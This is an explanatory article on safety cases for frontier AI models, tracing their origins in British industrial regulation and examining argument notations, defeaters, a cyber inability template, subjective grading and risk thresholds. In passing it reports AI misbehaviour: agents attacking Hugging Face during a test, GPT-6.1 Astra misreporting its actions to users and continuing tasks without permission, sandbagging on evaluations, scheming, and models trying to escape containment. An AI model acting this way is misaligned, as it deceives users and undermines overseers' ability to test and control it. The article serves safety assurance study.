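# Safety cases for frontier AI models and the use of subjective evaluation criteria

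## What a safety case is and why AI developers adopted it

A safety case is a written argument that draws on evidence to show why a particular system can be used safely enough for its intended purpose and surroundings. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, a reviewer checks it for flaws, and someone with authority, such as a regulator or a board of directors, decides whether the system may go ahead. British law has required safety cases from nuclear operators since the 1960s and later extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms and railways. Since 2024, AI companies and the British government have been adapting the method to the most capable AI models. Much of the evidence about these models consists of subjective judgments, by a person or another model, that an output was harmful, deceptive or useful to an attacker, a difficulty that rarely arises in inspecting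 a pressure vessel.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe. It is one kind of assurance case, which is the engineering term for an argument that a system has some stated property. Most writers on AI borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

### Objectives, argument, evidence and scope

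In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four components and illustrate them with a sketch for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. They do not claim that the sketch would be good enough for a real system.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or higher chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Early safety cases may have to use a looser objective, such as a capability threshold, which is a level of skill at some dangerous task that the model must not reach. Such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, so the developer must also give the reviewer a reason to think that a model below it is safe.

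The argument connects the objectives to the facts through a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the model meets the objectives. Engineers often draw this hierarchy as a diagram. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do serious harm even if someone, or the model itself, tried. The developer breaks this down into one claim for each dangerous capability. A reviewer has to check whether these smaller claims together imply the main one and whether the evidence supports each of them.

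In this scheme, evidence means observable facts: test results above all, but also expert judgements, forecasts, mathematical proofs and records of how the company manages risk. The sketch's evidence includes a consultation with experts on where the capability limits should be, so it draws on opinion before anyone has tested the model.

The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including the model version, its safeguards, who has access and for how long. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case. Scope is harder to define for AI than for a reactor because people use general-purpose models in open-ended ways, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one.

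In a safety case, unlike an ordinary test report, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A list of good practices is not enough to show that the system is safe, because a model may be dangerous even if the developer tested it with the best available methods.

### From nuclear licensing to the railways

Britain introduced safety case requirements in response to industrial accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, recounts how Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The Act, revised in 1965, created a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. In the chemical industry, an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy followed two years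 later. Seveso led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers that held dangerous substances had to write a "safety report", which was much the same as a safety case.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was a safety case for each installation. Railways followed in 1994, partly because of the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and partly because the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail and someone had to show that a network of separate companies was still safe as a whole. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996.

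Civil aviation adopted safety cases unevenly. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses them to win approval for new services or projects, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues conclude from their review that industries adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. They found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them, though practitioners mostly believe it does. AI developers have therefore adopted a respected practice whose effect on accidents nobody has measured.

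### Prescribing a design or arguing for safety

Before safety cases, regulators mostly told industry what to build and what to check. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore regulator, compares two British laws. The Power Press Regulations 1965 were prescriptive. They forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal. It required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the employer to work out which parts were dangerous and what fencing would be enough.

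Prescriptive rules have merits. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson suspects that active inspectors deserve much of the credit. Inspectors can also check compliance quickly, and two inspectors will usually agree. Prescription works less well when technology changes faster than the rules, or when the company understands its plant far better than the regulator does. A firm can then obey every rule and still run a plant that is dangerous in ways the regulator did not foresee.

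Under a safety case regime, the operator must identify the hazards, choose the controls and defend that choice to a regulator that can refuse the case. This differs from self-regulation because, in the regimes that Wilkinson describes, an operator commits an offence by running the installation in any way other than the one set out in the accepted case.

For AI, a prescriptive rule would name the tests a developer must run or the training techniques it must use. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better because experts have little confidence in which precise measures work, rules would quickly become outdated, the developers hold most of the expertise, and there are few enough developers for thorough review. They would still keep fixed rules for the risks that people understand best. They acknowledge that a regulator can check compliance with a rule consistently, whereas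 the review of a safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement, and an inadequate case may pass. Older industries have not solved this problem. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes a detailed guide for its inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), but in many of the sectors that Sujan and colleagues examined, the criteria for accepting a case were poorly defined, including what makes one "compelling".

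### Security cases

A security case has the same form as a safety case but addresses a different kind of threat. Safety engineers worry mainly about corrosion, human error and faulty software, which don't adapt to defences, while security engineers face adversaries who study the defences and change tactics. The two fields developed separately, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that safety engineers would find a phrase like "national security safety case" surprising.

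Test results for AI models can go out of date faster than those for physical components. If a valve survives 10,000 cycles in the laboratory, an engineer can estimate how an identical valve will behave next year. If a model refuses 10,000 attempts at a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past its safeguards), the result covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Attackers will keep looking for others, and one that works can spread on social media within hours. A refusal rate that was accurate in March may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond to attacks in June.

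Red teams are groups that developers engage to attack the developers' own systems. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a red team's failure to break a safeguard counts as evidence only alongside a separate argument that the team was capable enough and had good reason to try hard. Buhl and colleagues say developers should reopen a safety case when a new jailbreak appears.

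Safety cases for AI models have to deal with both sorts of threat. Misuse is an ordinary security problem. The model itself may also be a security problem because, unlike a valve, a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave better, or perform worse, than it otherwise would. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging.

### Frontier models and how developers test them

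A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. A Californian statute also defines the term, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that meet that definition and to their European counterpart, "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

Developers test such models in three main ways. One is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's internal evaluations suggested that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" cyber capability threshold in the company's risk framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

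A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on such tests than its predecessor. According to the report, this was because the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken and continued tasks without asking permission.

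A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one in which teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of their sealed training environment and reach the live internet.

Capability evaluations support inability arguments, which claim that a model cannot cause serious harm. Once a model can cause such harm, the developer has to argue either that safeguards will prevent it, which calls for safeguard tests, or that the model will reliably refrain from causing it, which calls for propensity evaluations among other evidence.

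### Adoption since 2024

AI developers had risk policies before they had safety cases. A frontier safety policy is a company's published plan for keeping the risks of its models acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy to September of that year. A typical policy lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds and promises stronger safeguards above them. The policy applies to the whole company, and a safety case has to establish two things it leaves unproven: that a particular model meets the policy's conditions, and that meeting them makes a model safe.

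AISI also took up safety cases because it expected future models to need them. In 2024 it reasoned that current models could not cause the most severe outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were sufficient evidence. More capable models would need other arguments, which nobody had written, so AISI began to sketch them early with partners that included two AI companies. Developers had shown interest too. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case with red-team validation one of its levels of deployment safeguard. But in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later AISI post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

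The matter became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company then paused some training and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until it had assessed the model's behaviour and validated its safeguards. In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. By November OpenAI was listing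 safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

Some safety engineers are critical of AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. They argue that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because testing found nothing wrong. This is somewhat unfair to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who do ask developers to build the case during development, and OpenAI's guidelines at least start with training. But the weakness is real, because a developer who can point to few design decisions must rely almost entirely on test results, and therefore on the people or systems that graded them.

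### Where judgement enters

Someone must decide how much risk a society will tolerate in return for a benefit. No experiment can show that one chance in ten million per year of a thousand deaths is the right limit. British industries have long made this decision using the rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable.

Someone or something must also grade the outputs. In OpenAI's containment test, the model either reaches the live internet or does not, and anyone with the logs can check. The honesty of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to grade. If the model tells a user that it "tidied up" a folder after deleting three files from it, one grader may call that deception and another a clumsy summary. A scoring rule whose result depends on the grader's opinion is a subjective criterion, whether the grader is a person or an AI model.

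Someone must also decide how strongly to believe the argument as a whole. A reviewer may accept the risk limit and every grade but still doubt that the claims together support the conclusion, or that the tests resemble real use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues want the developer to state its confidence in each claim, but AISI's researchers list how to quantify that confidence as an open problem.

These judgements need different remedies. A developer can measure disagreement between graders by having several of them score the same outputs, but more grading will not settle how much risk the public should bear. A stricter risk limit also does not help if the grades used to check whether a model meets it are unreliable.

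## How claims, arguments and evidence are connected

Work on AI safety cases uses two older notations for drawing the argument as a diagram. Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) has three basic elements, and goal structuring notation (GSN) has six.

### Two notations

In CAE, a claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test log or an expert's report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as a rule for getting from what is known or assumed to the claim.

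Claims near the top of a safety case are usually too vague to test directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a model cannot "uplift" cyberattackers, meaning raise them to the skill of a more capable class of attacker. A claim further down is that the model scored no higher than a junior security professional on a named set of tests, which anyone with the results can check.

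Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution refers to evidence. Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, gives "the hardware reliability analysis report" as an example of a solution. The other elements are context, which defines terms or operating conditions; assumptions, which the writer deliberately leaves unsupported; and justifications, which give the reason for choosing a strategy. One kind of arrow shows support and another shows context.

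A typical GSN diagram might begin with the goal that a control system is acceptably safe. The two goals below it are that the engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified and that they wrote the software to a suitable standard. A strategy splits the goal about hazards into one goal per hazard, and each of these ends in a solution.

The notation affects where a reviewer will find the definition of a word like "harmful". In GSN, the definition may be in a context box beside the main chain of support, where it is easy to miss. CAE has a separate kind of step for making a vague claim precise, and the writer has to defend that step like any other.

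### Five kinds of step

Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived a small set of reusable steps by studying the structure of real cases. Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE, allows only five: decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation (summarised in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*). Most steps also have a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound.

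Decomposition splits a claim into parts. A developer might divide "this model has no unacceptable dangerous capabilities" into claims about cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to examine. If a model fails tests of finding flaws in software, the developer may infer that it is also bad at finding flaws in the software that runs a power station. The side-claim here is that the tests, and the conditions in which the developer ran them, resemble the real activity.

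Calculation derives one number from others. Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of disguised requests for malware, and a separate filter misses 5 per cent of the replies it should block. Multiplying the two rates implies that 0.1 per cent of such requests get a harmful reply. But the multiplication is valid only if the 5 per cent figure comes from replies to disguised requests, because a disguise that works on the model may also work on the filter. If the filter misses half of those replies, the true rate is 1 per cent.

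Evidence incorporation is the lowest step, where a test log or report enters the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call the claim directly above the evidence the measured claim, and insist that it should state only what someone measured, for example that the model solved three of 40 tasks. A substitution step then leads to a useful claim, which states what the measurement means, for example that the model is poor at finding software flaws. Many test reports go straight from the log to the useful claim.

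### Concretion and the word "harmful"

Concretion makes a vague claim precise. For example, the claim "The model does not give harmful help with cyberattacks" is untestable until someone defines "harmful help", which can be defined in more than one way.

A developer could require that fewer than five of the model's replies to 500 requests written by security professionals contain working attack code. Anyone can test whether the code works by running it against a test machine. But a reply that explains in plain English where to look for the flaw would not count toward the limit, and a competent attacker might find it more useful than a script. The developer could instead require that trained graders mark fewer than five of the replies as "useful to an attacker". That would catch the plain-English reply, but the result would depend on what the graders think is useful.

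Safety cases often have good reason to include subjective criteria, because the objective test leaves out part of the harm that the original claim was about.

The graders' opinion then affects every claim above it. If they mark four of 500 replies as useful to an attacker, the measured claim is that *these graders* gave those marks, which reflects the graders as much as the model. To get from there to "the model rarely gives harmful help", the developer needs a substitution step, with side-claims that other qualified graders would give similar marks (reliability) and that the marks correspond to what attackers could really use (validity). A developer who enters "four of 500 replies were harmful" as evidence has assumed both side-claims.

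Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing evidence with measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy concerned with how far evidence supports a belief. One of them, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

A result of zero means the evidence is irrelevant. Suppose a model that rarely gives harmful help would pass the graders' test 95 per cent of the time, but lenient graders would also pass 60 per cent of dangerous models. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.6, and its base-ten logarithm is 0.2. If stricter graders would pass only 5 per cent of dangerous models, the ratio is 19 and the logarithm nearly 1.3. The model's score could be identical in both cases. Somebody still has to estimate these probabilities, but to use the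 formula, the assessor must consider how a dangerous model would have scored.

### Warrants

A warrant is the stated reason why the lower claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim above. In Assurance 2.0 the writer gives it in a written justification and puts the conditions it depends on into the side-claim. If W is the side-claim, C₁ to Cₙ are the lower claims and C is the claim above them, the step should have this form:

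(W and C₁ and C₂ … and Cₙ) implies C

Bloomfield and Rushby want the implication to be deductive, so that if everything on the left is true, C must be true. Where the lower claims only make C likely, they ask the writer to flag the step and treat it with special care.

AI developers will find this standard hard to meet. An aviation software engineer can cite an established theory of testing to explain why a certain kind of test coverage justifies the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. AI developers have no equally established theory of how far a model's failure on a set of tests predicts that it would also fail when used by a criminal. Lee and colleagues think that AI safety cases will have to rely on statistical and inductive reasoning, because developers do not build a model to a full specification and instead discover what it can do after training it.

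The two positions are closer than they look, because writing the step in deductive form keeps the uncertainty but moves it into W, where a reviewer can find it. An assumption such as "failure on these 40 tasks means that the model could not help a real attacker" looks much less secure when it is written out than when it is left as an unstated link between a test score and a conclusion.

### Defeaters

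A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, weakens or overturns a step of the argument. Doubts usually start out vague. A reviewer who doesn't trust the graders, for example, has to turn that distrust into a claim that can be investigated, such as "the graders knew which replies came from the developer's new model and marked them leniently".

A traditional assurance case builds a positive argument from evidence up to the top claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) adds doubts, called defeaters, to this structure and gives each one a smaller case that supports or refutes it. If the doubt is that graders were too lenient, for example, the developer might ask a new panel to mark the same replies without knowing their origin. If the marks barely change, the defeater is refuted, and the record stays in the file for later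 reviewers with the same doubt. If the marks change a lot, the developer has to repair the argument or ask someone to accept the remaining doubt as residual risk. An Assurance 2.0 case is incomplete until every defeater has been refuted or accepted as residual risk.

Defeaters protect against confirmation bias, since a team that has spent months arguing that its model is safe tends to find its own argument convincing. But the number of refuted defeaters is a poor measure of how hard the team has looked for flaws, because anyone can write 20 versions of the same easy objection.

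Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also includes a way to draw challenges. The German research institute fortiss specifies in its formal description of GSN that a defeater can apply to any element, including context. A reviewer can therefore challenge the definition of "harmful" as well as the scores that follow from it.

### The cyber inability template

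Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to make explicit an argument that developers already relied on when they published cyber test results. The argument is an inability argument, so it has to hold even if the model has no safeguards. The template is for deciding whether to deploy a model, and Goemans and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety.

Goemans and colleagues develop the part of the safety case that starts at claim C1.1, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. A full safety case would also include claims about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and about loss of control. They do not define "unacceptable" and regard doing so as a decision about values that must take the model's benefits into account. They also avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to one.

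They first split C1.1 into a claim about conventional cyberattacks, which use techniques people already understand and observe, and a claim, C2.2, about novel ones. The split is complete by definition, because every attack is either conventional or novel, but it puts everything the developer cannot foresee into C2.2.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model must not uplift a "Technical Non-Expert" in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. This attacker is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. The next level up is a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model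 that cannot enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. That inference is open to question, since an expert may be able to use a half-correct answer that would be worthless to a beginner. Goemans and colleagues also point out that the developer may not know what to put on the list, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks. The developer cannot let a model attack a real power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set of challenges tests whether the model can discover flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The grading is objective because the model either finds the string or does not.

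The pass mark is much less objective. To decide which score represents real uplift, the developer needs to know how a data analyst and a junior professional would do on the same tasks using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this by experiment, though study volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. They also allow experts to estimate the scores. They warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly, and that adding up scores may miss what a model can do when it combines several skills.

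The developer then chooses whether to test the model alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an aid to human volunteers in a controlled trial. These tests measure different things. An attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an automated agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model, so a developer that runs a trial with volunteers still needs the automated tests.

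The bottom of the chain is the result that the model did not reach the threshold, together with independent reviews to catch mistakes. The result means little unless the testers got the model to do its best. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To guard against lack of effort, testers following the template's most demanding standard keep improving the prompts, tools and additional training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a hostile state might get better results by training the model on a private collection of software flaws.

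Additional training is also the main defence against sandbagging. Training the model on examples of successful attacks should make it hard for the model to keep hiding its ability. Goemans and colleagues point out that this can fail if the examples are poor ones for that model, or if the model does not generalise from them to new tasks.

The objective grading at the bottom of the argument thus depends on a good deal of opinion higher up. Experts choose the risk models, may set the pass mark, and help decide which ways of running the tests are sufficient. The template relies mainly on decomposition and substitution, and much of the concretion is in its table of definitions. The table defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to the equivalent of the next level of skill. By this definition, a model that lets a data analyst launch ten times as many simple attacks gives no uplift, even though the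 additional attacks could do more harm. Goemans and colleagues themselves call for a measure that includes the number and scale of attacks.

The 2024 template's risk models also assume that a human attacker is using the AI system. It describes attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and leaves them for later research. Because OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, a developer using the template would have to add risk models without a human attacker.

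### The objection to claim C2.2

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, object that the template supports C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, with evidence but no argument. They consider this a misunderstanding of the notation's purpose, because a safety case should explain why the evidence justifies the claim.

In the template's text, C2.2 rests on evidence that the developer monitors the model and the wider world for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues label the argument steps for conventional attacks but name no step between C2.2 and this evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* supports the York view because it defines the argument as the link between the evidence and the claim.

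The template's reasoning does appear in prose. Nobody can write tests for attacks that do not yet exist, so the developer has to watch for them and react. Some notations also don't require the missing box. GSN permits an arrow straight from a goal to a solution, according to Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagramming software. Feakins and colleagues use GSN for their own example case, in which the lower goals rest directly on evidence.

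The objection gets stronger, however, when one tries to write the missing warrant, which would have to be something like "if the developer monitors well, keeps the case up to date and can withdraw the model quickly, novel attacks will not cause unacceptable harm". That holds only if the developer notices an attack before it does serious damage, and is willing and still able to shut down a product that earns money. Goemans and colleagues list defeaters against all of these conditions: harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, monitoring may not catch misuse of an open source model in time, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. They leave these defeaters unresolved and say that a full safety case would need to deal with them.

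The warrant also shows that this part of the template is not an inability argument, because monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards. They might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they are not evidence that the model cannot enable one. Feakins and colleagues quote C2.2 as claiming that the system poses "no risk" of a novel attack, whereas the evidence could at most support the weaker claim that the harm would stay within acceptable limits. Feakins and colleagues are therefore right, and the fault is more serious than a missing element in a diagram.

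### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They are concerned with catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

The cyber template is an inability argument. Google DeepMind has published another about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause such harm given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that it will consistently behave well. Deference arguments are meant for much more powerful systems, whose safety people may be unable to judge. The developer would instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers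 that it has reason to believe.

Inability arguments usually depend least on opinion, because a developer can often support them with tasks that have a definite answer. Trustworthiness arguments depend on qualities such as honesty, which graders may judge differently. Deference arguments use an AI system's judgement as the main evidence, so the developer needs a separate argument that this judgement is sound.

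Developers can combine the arguments. A company might use an inability argument for biological weapons and a control argument for cyberattacks, or use a control argument as a backup in case its trustworthiness argument is wrong. The backup gives less protection if both arguments rely on the same mistaken grading.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone do serious harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the assistant is incapable of this, and must show that its safeguards keep the risk low. It hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then uses the estimate in a mathematical model of how much such obstacles would deter real attackers. After release, it keeps updating the estimate so that it can respond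 if the safeguards become easier to evade.

In CAE terms, this case centres on a calculation that is only as reliable as its figure for red-team effort. The time spent is easy to record, but it is harder to judge when the red team has succeeded, because an incomplete or subtly wrong reply can still help an attacker. Suppose that one grader accepts a partial set of instructions after ten hours, and another rejects everything until a complete set appears after 100 hours. The safeguards look ten times stronger to the second grader, and that difference carries through to the estimate of risk.

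### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument depends on a limit to what the model can do, and developers are trying to raise that limit. In the cyber template, the whole argument about conventional attacks depends on the model scoring below a threshold. If a new version scores above the threshold, the claim about the result is false, the claims that depend on it lose their support, and the developer cannot repair the argument by testing more carefully.

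An argument that a model is unable to cause harm can also stop holding even if the developer doesn't change the model. Someone may find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further on specialist data. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public rankings of AI agents to see which methods work best, but they note that some people have reason to keep their improvements secret. They also recommend cautious thresholds, so that a modest gain in capability after release does not immediately make the model dangerous. If the model is open source, an argument that no longer holds is especially hard to deal with, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

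In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in the company's risk framework. No developer could credibly argue that such a model cannot help a data analyst work at the level of a junior security professional.

The announcement ruled out an inability argument for Astra's cyber risk, though it did not by itself prove that releasing the model would be unsafe. Evaluators can no longer rely mainly on counting hidden strings and must judge whether a blocked reply still gave away something useful, or whether an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Inability arguments are the easiest to support with objective grading, but developers lose them just as models become dangerous enough for the grading to matter most.

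### Reusable templates

Writing a new case for every model and risk takes a lot of work, so several groups have proposed templates that developers can fill in. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published the broadest templates discussed here. They want a common structure for many kinds of AI system, and they try it out on software that a government uses to evaluate tenders. Among earlier templates, the cyber template covers one risk, and a 2021 set by Bloomfield and others was mainly for autonomous vehicles.

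In one classification of the parts of a safety case, claims may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability. The classification also includes five types of argument, such as comparisons with another system and arguments from risk, and seven families of evidence, from test results and expert opinion to formal proofs and records of use. A template arranges these parts into a complete case, while a pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning for a recurring problem, such as what to do when the model changes after approval.

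The cyber template gives developers a definite list of attackers, tasks and doubts, but little help with a model that gives bad medical advice. The 2026 scheme can cover the medical model, but its categories overlap by design, and reviewers cannot tell how much to trust a piece of evidence from its placement in the "expert-driven" family.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a template to come with a theory, meaning a full technical justification that specialists have already examined, so that each new case only has to show that the theory applies. They would like standards bodies to publish such theories instead of guidelines. Feakins and colleagues are wary of anything that makes safety arguments into fixed rules. They criticise a proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues to turn such arguments into standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its setting. A good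 theory of AI testing would still be worth having, provided that developers had to show that it fitted their model.

Lee and colleagues propose, as one of their patterns for systems with no agreed right answer to test against, that the developer argue the new system is no worse than whatever people use already. For the tender software, the developer could compare its scores with those of a human panel. This makes a subjective judgement easier to work with, because nobody has to define a perfect evaluation. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the existing system often has no formal certification either. If the human panel routinely undervalues small firms, software that copies its scores will pass the comparison and undervalue them too.

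## Deciding what counts as safe enough

Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" in their cyber template. A developer that uses the template needs a definition, because the top-level claim of a safety case is that the risk is acceptable. Older industries use numbers and legal tests to decide what risk is acceptable. AI developers mostly rely on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument", which two careful readers could apply very differently.

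### What a complete claim has to fix

Nobody can check the claim "the model is safe to release". It could be completed like this, with invented numbers:

> The company offers version 2.1 of the model to registered British users through its website, with the filters switched on. Offered this way, the model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of helping with an attack that kills 50 or more people and would have failed without that help. This holds for 12 months after release or until the company changes the filters, connects the model to new tools or trains it further, whichever comes first.

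The claim now specifies the system, the setting, the harm, the tolerated risk and the period of validity. The filters are part of the system, so the claim does not cover a stolen copy that runs without them.

The harm is the hardest part to word. "Help without which an attack would have failed" needs a baseline, because the attacker could have got some help elsewhere. For help given to a novice making a biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Advice that a 2023 chatbot already gave would count as help under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

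A tolerated risk also needs a unit, such as per conversation or per year. If the chance of disaster is only one in ten million per conversation, but the model is used for a billion conversations a year, the developer should expect about 100 disasters a year.

How long a safety case remains valid should depend on events as well as dates. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for further training equal to 10 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

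Even a complete claim can leave out harm that matters. The example above would still be true if the model enabled a hundred attacks that each killed ten people.

### Numerical targets and integrity levels

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested that an annual risk of death from industrial activity is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. It also suggested that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year.

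Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy a large aircraft to have no more than about a one in a billion chance of happening per flight hour. They based this limit on past accident rates. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

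AI developers cannot copy this derivation, because they have no long record of catastrophes to start from and no settled list of ways a model can fail. The figure of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is illustrative.

Engineers also work backwards from a tolerable risk to the reliability a particular part needs. Suppose that pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and that the operator can tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. This requirement corresponds to safety integrity level 3, on a scale from 1 to 4, in the international standard IEC 61508. Nobody can test software long enough to confirm very low failure rates, so the standard also prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level.

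Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy planned for something similar, listing the controls a model would need at each "AI Safety Level". The company still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards, but it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue. Unlike integrity levels, the AI Safety Levels were not calculated from a tolerable frequency of disaster.

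### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator whose risk falls between the HSE's intolerable and broadly acceptable levels must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death in an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only by proving that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore compulsory even if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

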